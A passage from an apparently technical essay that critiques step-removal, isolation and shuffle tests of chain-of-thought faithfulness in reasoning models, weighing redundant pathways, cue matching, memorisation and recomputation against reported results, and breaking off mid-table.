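5. 32 − 14 = 18

Suppose a chain contains all five steps, and a simple reader that can't do arithmetic answers 18 whenever it finds at least one complete solution. Deleting step 1 or 2 leaves the second solution complete, and deleting step 3, 4 or 5 leaves the first complete. The answer never changes, so necessity is 0 out of 5.

If the chain had contained only the first solution, deleting either step would have changed the answer, and necessity would have been 100%. Adding a correct check therefore moves the score from its maximum to its minimum, even though the reader works the same way in both cases. Removing two steps at once would reveal the dependence, since six of the ten possible pairs include a step from each solution.

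Exact redundancy of this kind may be rare inside language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination among their components, whose effects more often add up. But additive effects are enough to produce low necessity. Suppose either solution alone makes a model 90% confident of 18, and both together make it 99% confident. Breaking one solution lowers confidence by nine points, but at temperature zero the model still writes 18, so the test records no change.

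### Would redundancy need a thousand routes?

The sixteen-model version of Basu and Chakraborty's paper contains a mathematical argument against redundant pathways. They suppose that a model has $k$ independent routes to its answer, each of them sufficient. Removing one step can disrupt at most $1/k$ of the routes, so they conclude that necessity can be at most $1/k$. Rearranged, and leaving out their rounding, this says

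$$k \le \frac{1}{\text{necessity}}$$

GPT-5.4 has a necessity of 0.1% on film reviews, so the formula gives $k \le 1{,}000$. Basu and Chakraborty instead write that it implies $k \ge 1{,}000$. They rightly call a thousand routes to a verdict on a film review implausible. From this they conclude that redundancy can't explain the result.

The inequality limits the number of routes to a thousand, but it doesn't require more than one. Two routes would satisfy it, for example, because 0.1% is less than 50%.

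An earlier step in the argument also depends on the unjustified assumption that the share of routes a deletion disrupts equals the share of answers it changes. In the duck-egg chain, every deletion disrupts one of the two routes, but none changes the answer. Two complete routes with no step in common already reduce necessity to zero, so adding more routes can't lower it further.

The formula is more useful for high scores. Basu and Chakraborty report a necessity of 91% for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which gives $k \le 1.1$, so the model would have only one route if the score is real. But they also take MiniMax-M2.5's 37% as a sign of about three routes, and three separate routes would give a necessity of zero.

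The 50% maximum for two routes applies only when the routes share no steps. A chain might have nine shared steps and two alternative last steps, either of which completes the solution. Deleting any shared step breaks both routes, so 9 of the 11 steps, or 82%, are necessary.

Necessity equals $1/k$ for a model that picks one of $k$ separate routes at random, with equal chances, and has no fallback if that route is incomplete. If every written step belongs to a route, deleting a step has a $1/k$ chance of breaking the chosen route. For such a model, the duck-egg chain would have a necessity of 50%, and a necessity of 0.1% would require a thousand routes.

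GPT-5.4's necessity score rules out such a model. GPT-5.4 wrote about seven steps per review, and on chains of that length, any model that depends on at least one written step and has no fallback must score at least one in seven, or about 14%. So GPT-5.4 either had a fallback or didn't depend on its written steps. The fallback could have been another line of reasoning in the chain, or the review itself, which was still in the prompt.

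Basu and Chakraborty say information theory can strengthen their argument. They define a step as informationally necessary if it carries information about the answer beyond what the question and the other steps provide. In the duck-egg chain, each of the five steps adds no such information, because the other four already settle the answer. The new definition therefore misses redundant steps for the same reason the old test does.

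Low necessity does limit something, though not the number of routes. Write $R_1, \dots, R_k$ for the routes, each a set of steps, and suppose the model gives its answer $a$ whenever at least one route is complete. Deleting a step changes the answer only if the step belongs to every route, because any route without it survives. So for a chain of $n$ steps,

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{|R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_k|}{n}$$

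which is the share of steps common to every route. For example, both duck-egg solutions could start from a shared step, 3 + 4 = 7. The first would continue with 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18, and the second would be as before. The chain would have six steps, of which only the shared one is necessary, and necessity would be 17%.

Deleting a step can also disrupt a model in other ways, which raises measured necessity. Measured necessity is therefore an upper limit on the share of steps common to every route to the verdict. For GPT-5.4, that share was at most about one step in a thousand. Recomputation counts as a route and uses no written steps, so if it is available, the share is zero however much the written routes overlap.

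### Repetition and separate lines of reasoning

Writing the first duck-egg solution twice would also give a necessity of zero, so the removal test doesn't distinguish a second line of reasoning from a copy of the first. But only a separate calculation helps to catch mistakes. If a model writes 16 − 3 − 4 = 8, repeating the line gives the same wrong total of $16, while the other solution gives $18 and reveals the error. Even separate calculations can share a misreading. If the model misreads the problem as saying that the woman bakes with five eggs, both solutions give $16.

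Zhai and colleagues deleted 11,549 steps one at a time, and only 205 deletions (1.8%) changed the answer. They required an immediate answer of at most 64 tokens, which left the model little room to redo the computation in writing. But the prompt included the problem and a note that a step was missing, which could have encouraged the model to fill the gap.

The paper doesn't make it entirely clear which model gave the answers. If an outside model did, the experiment would show how much information the text contains rather than what the reasoning model needs. The methods section describes a prompt for the reasoning model, but a figure caption says that critical deletions flip "the judge's answer", and GPT-4o mini serves as an outside judge elsewhere in the paper. The judge in the caption is probably the reasoning model, which is also called a judge in one of the paper's tables.

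Even so, most of those steps could be unnecessary even if the chain contains no second line of reasoning. Deleting one step usually leaves the end of the chain intact, and the end often reveals the answer. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the last 5% of the steps were enough to recover the right answer in all 120 chains tested.

Zhai and colleagues also looked for the shortest opening of each chain that led to the right answer. The median length was one step in six of the eight combinations of model and test set. But they never tried an opening with no steps, so a problem that the model could solve without any chain also counts as needing one step. The models needed more steps on harder problems. DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 1.6 steps on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 19.0 on the hardest, and it needed all 45 steps on one base-conversion problem.

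How much of a chain is redundant also depends on which model answers from it. On MATH-500, about 91% of the average chain written by Qwen3-30B-Thinking was superfluous when Qwen3 itself answered, but only 31% was when GPT-4o mini answered. Much of the apparent redundancy may be work that Qwen3 can do without writing it down, rather than information that the text repeats, though GPT-4o mini could also be worse at mathematics.

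One chain in the study contains both repetition and separate reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 141 steps about seating people around a table. It set up a suitable method in the first step, then tried the method again with different choices of events, checked it on a smaller case, and went through several rounds of "let me check one more time". The smaller case is a separate check, but another pass over the same count may only repeat the earlier work.

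Zhai and colleagues attribute this excess to training that rewards correct answers regardless of length. They present a proof that, under such rewards, no model that stops after a finite average time can be optimal. The theorem is wrong as stated. If a problem needs $K$ successful moves and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a model that stops after its $K$th success will always solve the problem, taking $K/p$ attempts on average. The model has to detect its own successes, but their proof assumes that too. It is still true that such training doesn't penalise a second solution or a repeated one, so it is not surprising to find both.

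In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin and colleagues removed steps cumulatively. They first filtered out the steps that gave the answer away, then took the shortest opening of each chain that was still sufficient for a correct answer. They kept removing steps from this opening as long as the model answered correctly in at least four out of five attempts and the remaining text stayed reasonably probable under the model. Between 18.0% and 30.8% of the steps remained on MATH-500, depending on the model, and between 23.0% and 28.1% on HARP, a larger collection of competition problems.

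These are shares of the opening, so the core is an even smaller share of the whole chain. Nikankin and colleagues restricted the search to the opening partly to avoid chains with several complete routes, so the surplus is not just checking done after the answer. They say that intervening on a single step often has no measurable effect, so they worked with sets of steps.

The size of the core depended on the order of removal. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, it averaged 30.8% of the opening when signals from inside the model guided the removals, 33.4% when the order was random, and 42.5% when Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what to remove. If a chain had only one minimal set of steps, and removing the others never did any harm, every order would end with that set. Some chains therefore seem to contain more than one minimal set, as the redundant-pathways account predicts. However, the sets may overlap heavily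 or differ only in which of two restatements they keep, and five attempts per set is a noisy test.

Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, separate useful redundancy from waste. For three open models on graduate-level science questions, they attribute 6.6% of steps to verification or exploration and 49.0% to "path inefficiency". Llama 3.1 8B labelled how each pair of steps was related, GPT-5 Mini judged which steps were redundant, and a program searched for a short path through the remaining steps that respected the inferred dependencies. They did not delete steps and query the three open models again.

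The 6.6% is the share of steps removed when the program merges steps with the same content, so it is closer to a measure of repetition than of verification. It was zero in the shortest third of chains and 19.2% in the longest third. A second solution that uses different intermediate results would mostly not be merged. If GPT-5 Mini judged the second duck-egg solution redundant, all three of that solution's steps, 60% of the chain, could count as path inefficiency. So the 49.0% may include some of the separate lines of reasoning that would make an answer robust.

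The graph that Liu and colleagues use has a similar limitation. It keeps only one minimal set of supporting steps for each conclusion, so a complete alternative solution ends up "off-path". But they estimate how much the model relies on a step separately from its position in the graph, using how much the earlier steps help the model predict each later step and the answer. An off-path step can look redundant to a reader and still have a large effect on what the model writes next.

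Necessity scores for reduced chains need the same caution. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes an algorithm that rebuilds chains from training data, keeping only necessary and sufficient steps, without losing accuracy. This selection should itself give the chains high necessity. Cutting the duck-egg chain down to its first solution raises necessity from 0 to 100%, even though the simple reader is the same. The three removed steps weren't needed to get the answer, but that doesn't show that the reader ignored them when they were present.

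### When one step should not be enough

Basu and Chakraborty's main reply to the redundancy objection is that a real pathway should need at least two steps, so single steps should not suffice. The duck-egg chain partly supports them. No single step is a complete solution, so the simple reader never answers 18 from one step, and sufficiency is 0. Redundant routes of this kind should produce low necessity and low sufficiency, but the general-purpose models that Basu and Chakraborty call decorative mostly show low necessity and high sufficiency.

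The reply holds if every route needs at least two written steps, no single step states the result, and the model can't supply the missing steps itself. The last condition matters a great deal, as the duck-egg problem shows when the reader can work out one missing step silently:

| Chain | Reader | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solution only | Needs a complete solution | 100% | 0% |
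| Both solutions | Needs one complete solution | 0% | 0% |
| Both solutions | Picks one at random, no fallback | 50% | 0% |
| First solution only | Can supply one missing step | 0% | 100% |
| Both solutions | Can supply one missing step | 0% | 40% |

When the chain contains only the first solution, both scores reverse if the reader can supply one step itself. This is the most extreme form of the pattern that Basu and Chakraborty call decorative, but the reader completes the calculation every time and has no second route in the text. A current model can certainly multiply nine by two without writing it down, and the price is in the question. High sufficiency on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence against reasoning from the steps, and it doesn't support redundant pathways either.

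Some of Basu and Chakraborty's other results are closer to the pattern they require of real pathways in their reply. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, removing a step changed DeepSeek-V3.2's answer 2.4% of the time, but a single step alone recovered the answer only 64.5% of the time. On news topics, the figures were 2.4% and 55.7%. Several steps that support one another could produce this pattern. Cue matching could too, because reasoning about a multiple-choice question often discusses the wrong options, and a step about one of them might mislead the model when shown alone.

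The reply is strongest for problems that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, where the evidence favours the view that the model really combines steps. Nikankin and colleagues deleted every step that was sufficient by itself, then kept only the chains whose remaining steps together still led to the right answer. All the cores described above come from these chains. A model that only matched single cues should have failed on them. The filter is imperfect, since a step that led to the right answer in three out of five attempts could stay in, but it is hard to see how reacting to one sentence at a time could explain most of these results.

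## How an answer can follow from a single cue

Most film reviews are much easier than those filtered maths problems, and a single word can be enough to classify one. Suppose the whole review is "stirring". On the cue-matching account, the model detects that word, which appeared mostly in praise in its training data and so makes "positive" far more probable than "negative". The verdict is almost settled before the model writes any reasoning. The sentences it then writes before giving its answer each repeat the cue or the verdict, for instance by saying that "stirring" has positive connotations or that the tone is enthusiastic.

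The idea that a model can answer from a single cue is older than chains of thought. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026) describes as passing a test by picking up accidental patterns in the data. In one early case, models had to read two sentences and judge whether the second followed from the first. Some models did well from the second sentence alone, because the people who wrote the test items had left telltale patterns in it.

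In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) wrote sentence pairs in which following a tempting cue gives the wrong answer. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. Models that had scored well on the usual test mostly answered that it did. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected similar cases from vision and language, and defined a shortcut as a rule that works on the standard test but fails under harder conditions. Those models were far weaker than current ones and wrote no reasoning, but researchers can still test a model the same way, by writing examples where the cue no longer matches the right answer and checking which one the model follows.

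### Valid cues, accidental cues and remembered answers

*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) classes surface pattern matching, memorised answers and correlations between keywords and answers as shortcuts, in contrast to genuine inference. But a keyword can be valid evidence for an answer. In the one-word review, "stirring" is the only evidence available, so using it is the right method, and low necessity on such a review is not a fault.

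The chain needn't be misleading either. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat memorised patterns that bypass the written reasoning as a failure of completeness, and call such a chain "lossy, not false". A chain that mentions "stirring" includes the real basis for the verdict, even if the rest is padding.

An accidental cue is a feature that appeared alongside an answer in training without being a reason for it. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes an AI agent that learned to answer factual questions by searching the web. In training, these questions came with a meaningless tag that resembled a web index number. When the same tag appeared in maths problems, where searching didn't help, the measure of search calls rose by 39.2 points on GSM8K and 19.9 on a harder set. Not every such correlation becomes a cue; for example, when maths problems came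 with programming-related tags in a parallel experiment, the tags had almost no effect on how often the agent ran code for the main set of factual questions.

When a model remembers an answer, the cue is the whole problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as near-exact retrieval of text the model has seen before, which typically survives only small changes in wording. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so a model could have stored the duck-egg problem together with its answer, 18 dollars. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) proposes two edits that separate recall from silent calculation. Changing a number in the problem should change a calculated answer but not a recalled one. Paraphrasing the problem may make recall fail but should not affect calculation.

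Removing the cue is less informative. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts reasoning as a shortcut if the answer is right with a hint and wrong without it. This test works when the experimenter already knows the hint is illegitimate. But nobody can judge the review without the word "stirring", so the test would count relying on it as a shortcut even though it is good evidence.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models to compute $(a-b)\times c$ and keep the remainder after division by 38, writing down $a-b$ on the way. The models showed more signs of skipping that intermediate value when $c$ was 0, 2 or 19, which the study treats as shortcuts to the answer 0. Of these cues, only $c=0$ guarantees that answer. When $c$ is 19, the answer is 0 only if $a-b$ is even, about half the time, and when $c$ is 2, it is 0 about one time in nineteen.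 Because the result combines all three values, it can't show whether the models learned an unreliable shortcut or learned that anything times zero is zero.

### When cues conflict

Basu and Chakraborty tried to test cue matching directly by writing items with known cues. They made 400, with 100 for each of four tasks. One set of reviews contains a single keyword, and another contains two or three opposing signals. The third task is classification from three independent features, and the fourth chains three or four arithmetic operations. They then ran their usual removal test. Their methods section mentions only DeepSeek-V3.2, but the results cover four models:

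| Necessity | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Opus | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with one cue | 8% | 3% | 18% | 100% |
| Reviews with conflicting cues | 28% | 35% | 30% | 99% |
| Three features | 7% | 11% | 35% | 66% |
| Sequential arithmetic | 18% | 7% | 43% | 98% |

MiniMax-M2.5's scores are hard to believe because every deletion changed its verdict on one-cue reviews. Misread replies are again a more likely explanation than careful reasoning.

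The other three models all had higher necessity on conflicting reviews. Claude's increase is far too large to be due to chance. GPT-OSS-120B's is only about two standard errors if each review counts as one observation. Its baseline is also odd, because it scored 18% on reviews with one clear keyword but 0.3% on real reviews, which are usually less clear-cut.

The low scores on one-cue reviews count against redundant pathways in one respect. Each review contains a single piece of evidence, so the verdict's stability can't have come from several independent considerations. But the model may again have reacted to the keyword in the review rather than to anything in the steps.

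Basu and Chakraborty designed the experiment to find out whether the cues in a task control necessity, and the rise under conflict suggests that they do. It doesn't reveal how the model handles them. Give each cue a weight $w_i$, positive for praise and negative for criticism. A model might weigh all the cues, or it might follow only the strongest:

$$\text{weighing: } \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big) \qquad \text{following: } \operatorname{sign}(w_j), \text{ where } |w_j| \text{ is largest}$$

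Suppose a review calls a film dazzling (+3), slow (−2) and thin (−2), and a model relies only on a chain with one step about each word. A model that adds up the cues gets −1 and answers "negative". Deleting either criticism changes the total to +1, so two of the three steps are necessary. A model that follows the strongest cue answers "positive" because of "dazzling". Only deleting that step changes its answer, so one of the three steps is necessary. If all three steps had repeated the same cue, none would have been necessary for either model. We would therefore expect necessity to rise in both models when cues conflict.

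Another possible explanation is that a review with evenly matched praise and criticism has no clear right label. The model may only slightly favor one label, so any change to the prompt could change its answer. Rewording a step instead of deleting it would show how much of the 28 to 35% comes from this.

A few more reviews could show whether a model weighs all the cues or follows only the strongest. Suppose it answers "positive" to "dazzling but slow" and to "dazzling but thin", but "negative" to a review with all three words. It must have combined the two criticisms, since a model that follows only the strongest cue would still have answered "positive". The test should vary the word order, in case the model simply favours the last cue.

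The three-feature task is harder to interpret. Necessity should be low if each feature is enough to identify the category, because the features are then redundant, and high if the category depends on all three. The three models' scores range from 7% to 35%, with no consistent change from the one-cue reviews.

For DeepSeek and Claude, necessity was lower on sequential arithmetic than on conflicting reviews. Recomputation explains this more easily than cue matching does, because no single feature of a chained calculation is enough to determine the result.

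All three models had higher necessity on these problems than on GSM8K. The synthetic problems were new, so remembered GSM8K answers could explain some of the gap. But the two sets also differ in other ways, including how often the chains restate their results.

### Where one cue could be enough

Short reviews suit cue matching best, but even there a cue has to be more than a single word. GPT-5.4 labelled 96.6% of the SST-2 reviews correctly, which would be very unlikely if it treated "slow" the same way whether or not "never" came before it. The cue could also be a phrase or the general tone, but the more of the review a cue covers, the less this explanation differs from saying that the model read the review and judged it.

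News topics have strong cues too, such as "striker" or "quarterly profit", though a report on a football club's share price would contain both kinds. On this task, the steps do seem to affect the model's answer. GPT-OSS-120B changed its category after 1.0% of removals but 46.9% of isolations, with the article in the prompt both times. If it had answered from the article alone, the second figure should have been nearly as low as the first, unless the program misread the isolation replies in particular. Lone steps about rejected categories may be misleading the model on this task too.

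Some medical questions depend on a telltale finding. Basu and Chakraborty describe a 61-year-old man who, two weeks after a cardiac catheterisation, had kidney injury, a net-like skin discolouration and a raised count of one type of white blood cell. The contrast dye used in the procedure can also injure the kidneys, but usually within one to three days. The delay and the skin pattern suggest cholesterol crystals from an artery wall instead, and Claude Opus gave that diagnosis after eleven steps. It may have weighed the findings, or it may have recognised a textbook combination, as an experienced doctor might. The model's necessity of 1.7% on medical questions is consistent with both explanations. Even recognising the combination would involve several findings together rather than a single cue.

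Multi-step arithmetic with new numbers is the hardest case for the single-cue account. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that frontier models have absorbed the whole duck-egg calculation "as a single pattern". A pattern that works only for those numbers is a remembered answer, but to get the right result for any numbers, the model must still subtract and multiply somehow.

Their contrasting example is Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba. When they removed the subtraction step from its chain, it answered $32 instead of $18, and they conclude that it needed the step. It probably did, but without the step the model seems to have multiplied the first number in the problem, 16 eggs, by the $2 price, which gives the value of all the eggs. That looks more like a shortcut than anything Claude did on the same problem, where Claude's answer stayed at $18 whichever step they removed.

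### Familiar problems as cues

A better reply for defenders of cue matching is that a familiar type of math problem can itself be a cue. The phrase "she sells the rest" might prompt the model to subtract what she uses and multiply by the price. This claim is weaker than the original, because the cue now selects a method and the model still has to combine the numbers. But it still predicts that the model will tend to apply the usual method to a problem that looks familiar but needs a different one.

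*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge et al., 2025) tested this with 97 well-known puzzles, edited to make them trivial. In one puzzle, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, though proving it takes some work. The edited version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off, leaving every chameleon maroon. All ten models did worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. OpenAI's o1 fell from 86.7% to 59.8%, and the later o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%.

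To check whether the familiar wording was responsible, they moved 64 of the trivial puzzles to new settings with the same logic, for example by replacing the chameleons with football fans. These are some of the scores on that subset:

| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
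| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model tested did better in the new setting, which is good evidence that familiar wording had misled them. In the new setting, o1 regained only 9 of the 27 points it had lost, so either the underlying structure also acts as a cue or the model had other difficulties. o3's gain of five points amounts to about three puzzles.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reports lower scores on 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles, with o3 at 59.7% and GPT-4o at 29.5%. Some of these errors are weak evidence. In one riddle, for example, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting its fur wet, and the model must say whether the river is more likely to be frozen or the dog to be bald.

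Some newer models still follow a cue when it is misleading. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested models on riddles that need an inventive reading and on versions with no trick. Claude Opus 4.6 used inventive reasoning on about 78% of the versions without a trick and GPT-5.4 on about 68%, compared with 3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question in the form of a riddle usually has a trick, and Claude and GPT-5.4 often relied on that cue even when there was none.

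A model can explain away a detail that should rule out the familiar method. In the classic rabbit-breeding problem, the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version with a pair that is "permanently infertile". A reasoning model interpreted this as temporary infertility and went back to the usual growth pattern. A cue can therefore determine the method even when the model uses written steps to carry it out.

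This happens much less in school arithmetic. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reverses problems by giving the original answer and asking for one of the original numbers. The duck-egg problem, for example, could state that the woman earns $18 and ask how many eggs she bakes with. On GSM8K, a 32-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.6% on the original problems and 96.5% on the reversed ones. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 52.1% to 41.4%.

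A fall like Llama's is ambiguous because changing the numbers in a problem also changes its mathematical constraints, so the new version may be harder (*Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, 2026). The larger model's stable score is more informative, since neither a stored answer nor the usual method would solve the reversed problems. Across all the models, only 1.4% of answers to reversed GSM8K problems matched the original answer. Even that figure may overstate the role of memory, because the reversed problem contains the original answer, which a model could have copied.

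Memorisation may still inflate some scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues found in 2024 that models did better on public maths tests than on new, equivalent ones. The gap was larger for models more likely to reproduce test problems, according to the summary in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026).

*Darmok* (2026) tested a more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on cryptic crosswords published before and after its training cutoff. Claude's first-pass score was 78.5% on the 13 older puzzles and 83.9% on the three newer ones. Google's Gemini, whose training ended before any of the puzzles appeared, also scored higher on the newer ones by a similar amount, so they were probably easier. The results show no sign that Claude remembered answers, but three puzzles are too few to rule that out.

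A model can also ignore its steps without relying on a single cue. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) fine-tuned a small model to solve equations. One version wrote the current equation after every operation, and another listed only the operations. During the test, a program sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides.

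With a 20% chance of a disturbance at each operation, the version that listed only operations gave 473 correct answers, 65.3% of them despite a disturbed chain. The version that wrote out the equations gave 333, only 26.4% of them despite a disturbed chain. But the operations-only version was no more accurate than a model trained to answer without any reasoning. Its answers often stayed correct when the steps were disturbed because the steps contributed little. It wasn't matching a single cue either, since no single number in an equation determines $x$.

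## What each account predicts when the steps are shuffled

Shuffling a model's reasoning steps is another way to test whether it combines them. Basu and Chakraborty argue that adding and then multiplying gives a different result from multiplying and then adding, so a new order should disrupt a model that works through its steps in sequence, even if the chain contains several such sequences. A model that reacts to single cues should give the same answer in any order. GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on film reviews in only 0.1% of shuffles, which Basu and Chakraborty call "inconsistent with sequential reasoning of any kind".

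Other models changed their answers much more often. The table shows how often shuffling did this, next to the figures for removing one step:

| Model | Shuffled, SST-2 | One step removed, SST-2 | Shuffled, GSM8K | One step removed, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.4% | 14.8% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.4% | 10.8% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
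| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.2% | 0.3% | 9.4% | 10.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 38.1% | 37.1% | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 18.1% | 6.4% | 90.8% | 88.7% |

Claude changed its answer in 22.4% of shuffles on film reviews but only 2.4% on arithmetic, and DeepSeek-V3.2 shows a similar gap. This is the reverse of what one would expect, because later arithmetic steps use the results of earlier ones, while calling a film "slow" is a criticism wherever the remark appears.

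### Changes that the new order may not have caused

On the sentiment task, Claude changed its verdict in 22.4% of cases when given all its steps in shuffled order, but in only 8.6% when given a single step. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures are 16.4% and 3.3%. Neither main account explains why a model would return to its original verdict more often with less of its chain.

The prompts or the scoring might explain it. The removal and isolation prompts are worded differently, and the sixteen-model version of the paper doesn't include the shuffle prompt. For film reviews, the scoring program takes the last sentiment word in the reply, so it would read "negative, with nothing positive about it" as "positive". If prompts with a full chain lead to longer replies, they will also lead to more of these errors. The raw replies would show whether this happened.

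MiniMax-M2.5's arithmetic answers changed in 26.8% of shuffles, close to its rates for removal and isolation. Shuffling keeps every step, so this is another sign that something other than the edits caused most of the changes. Nemotron-Ultra's arithmetic answers changed in 90.8% of shuffles, 88.7% of removals and 88.9% of isolations. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that it reasons in sequence but often makes mistakes, since it got only 43% of the problems right. It's hard to tell whether they're right, because rates this high leave little room for the tests to differ, and misread replies would produce the same pattern.

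A repeat of the full chain in its original order, with the same prompt wording, would settle much of this. The $2n+3$ probes don't include one. With $a$ again for the original answer, the effect of order is

$$\text{shuffle sensitivity} - \Pr\left[A(\text{all steps, original order}) \neq a\right]$$

Claude might also change some verdicts when it gets its own chain back intact, so the order of the steps would explain only the part of the 22.4% above that rate.

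Short chains cause a smaller problem, because a random shuffle can leave the steps in their original order. This happens half the time with two steps and one time in six with three. Claude's arithmetic chains average 2.8 steps, and Basu and Chakraborty don't mention discarding unchanged orders, so some of its shuffled chains may have been identical to the originals. Even if half were, the corrected figure would still be below 5%.

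### Five ways to reach the answer

Suppose that a better test finds no effect of order. This would count in favour of cue matching only if the alternatives predicted an effect, and most of them don't:

| How the model gets its answer | One step removed | One step alone | Steps shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to a single cue | Same, if another step has a cue | Same, if that step has a cue | Same |
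| Adds up independent evidence | Same, unless the evidence is close | Same, if that step agrees with the total | Same |
| Follows one of several chains in sequence | Same, if another chain is complete | Lost | Changes if every chain is out of order |
| Solves the problem again | Same | Same | Same |
| Copies a stated answer | Same, if another step states it | Same, if that step states it | Same |

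Shuffling should affect only a model that must follow its steps in sequence. In one form of the redundant-pathways account, probably the most plausible one for a film review, the model adds up independent evidence. The order of the evidence doesn't change the total, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% on sentiment is what one would expect from a model that combines several good reasons.

Even sequential reasoning can survive many shuffles if there is more than one route. Take the duck-egg chain with both solutions, and a reader that goes through it once and can use a line only after the lines it depends on. The first solution works if $16-3-4=9$ comes before $9\times2=18$, which happens in half of all orders. The second works if the final subtraction comes after both multiplications, which happens in a third. The solutions share no lines, so the chance that both fail is

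$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{2}{3}=\frac{1}{3}$$

This reader has a shuffle sensitivity of 33%, compared with 50% if the chain contains only the first solution. Basu and Chakraborty are right that shuffling would disrupt some of the routes, but the answer changes only when it disrupts all of them.

Their argument does rule out a model that needs steps in a strict order and has no fallback, at least for short sequences. GPT-5.4 wrote about seven steps per review, enough for three separate two-step routes. If it had needed at least one of those routes in its original order, it would have lost all three in one shuffle out of eight, or 12.5%. GPT-5.4's 0.1% is far below that.

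When cues conflict, the original prediction can reverse. Suppose again that the steps call a film dazzling (+3), slow (−2) and thin (−2), in that order. A careful reader that adds up the cues gets −1 and answers "negative" in any order, so its shuffle sensitivity is 0%. A shallow reader that follows only the first cue answers "positive", but changes its answer when "slow" or "thin" comes first. This happens in two thirds of random orders, so its shuffle sensitivity is 67%. A reader that follows only the last cue starts with "negative" and changes its answer only when "dazzling" comes last, so its shuffle sensitivity is 33%. Some of Claude's 22.4% could come from mixed reviews where the last cue decided the verdict, and the synthetic reviews with conflicting cues would be a good place to check.

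### Writing a chain and reading one

The example about adding and multiplying concerns the order of operations, whereas shuffling a finished chain changes only the order of the sentences. If someone moves $9\times2=18$ above $16-3-4=9$, both lines are still true and the line now on top still contains the answer, 18. Order matters while the model is writing, because it has to find the 9 before it can multiply it, but in a finished chain each line already states its result.

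Several training experiments suggest that step order matters a great deal when a model writes out its reasoning. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on 4,618 correct chains written by a reasoning model. They repeated the training with some or all of the steps in random order. Before training, the model averaged 56.7% on four sets of maths problems.

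| Training chains | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct and in order | 66.3% |
| One third of steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| Two thirds of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| In order, but with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| In order, but with half the digits random | 64.2% |

Shuffling all the steps removed the benefit of training, while wrong answers and random digits reduced it much less. The model trained on shuffled chains still wrote long replies that looked like reasoning. But more than 92% of them opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider, and some referred to calculations the model had never made. The shuffled steps were longer than the sentences in Basu and Chakraborty's tests, because Li and colleagues split the chains where the reasoning changed direction or included a check.

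Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, wanted to let people read a model's reasoning chains while making it harder for competitors to train on them. Mathematicians often state a lemma before its proof, and readers can still follow the argument. The researchers therefore moved each intermediate conclusion ahead of its reasoning, and also removed remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait". In most comparisons, human readers found the rewritten chains about as informative as the originals. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the rewritten chains solved 25.8% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 43.8% for one trained on the originals. These experiments combined both changes, so the new order may account for only part of the loss.

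### Shuffled chains with no room to start again

Chen and colleagues, whose forced-answer experiments showed how much models can recompute, also tested models on shuffled chains. They gave each model its own chain with the lines in random order and made it answer immediately. The only new test set here is CodeElo, a set of competitive programming problems.

| Accuracy, original order → lines shuffled | AIME 2025 | CodeElo | GPQA-Diamond |
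|---|---|---|---|
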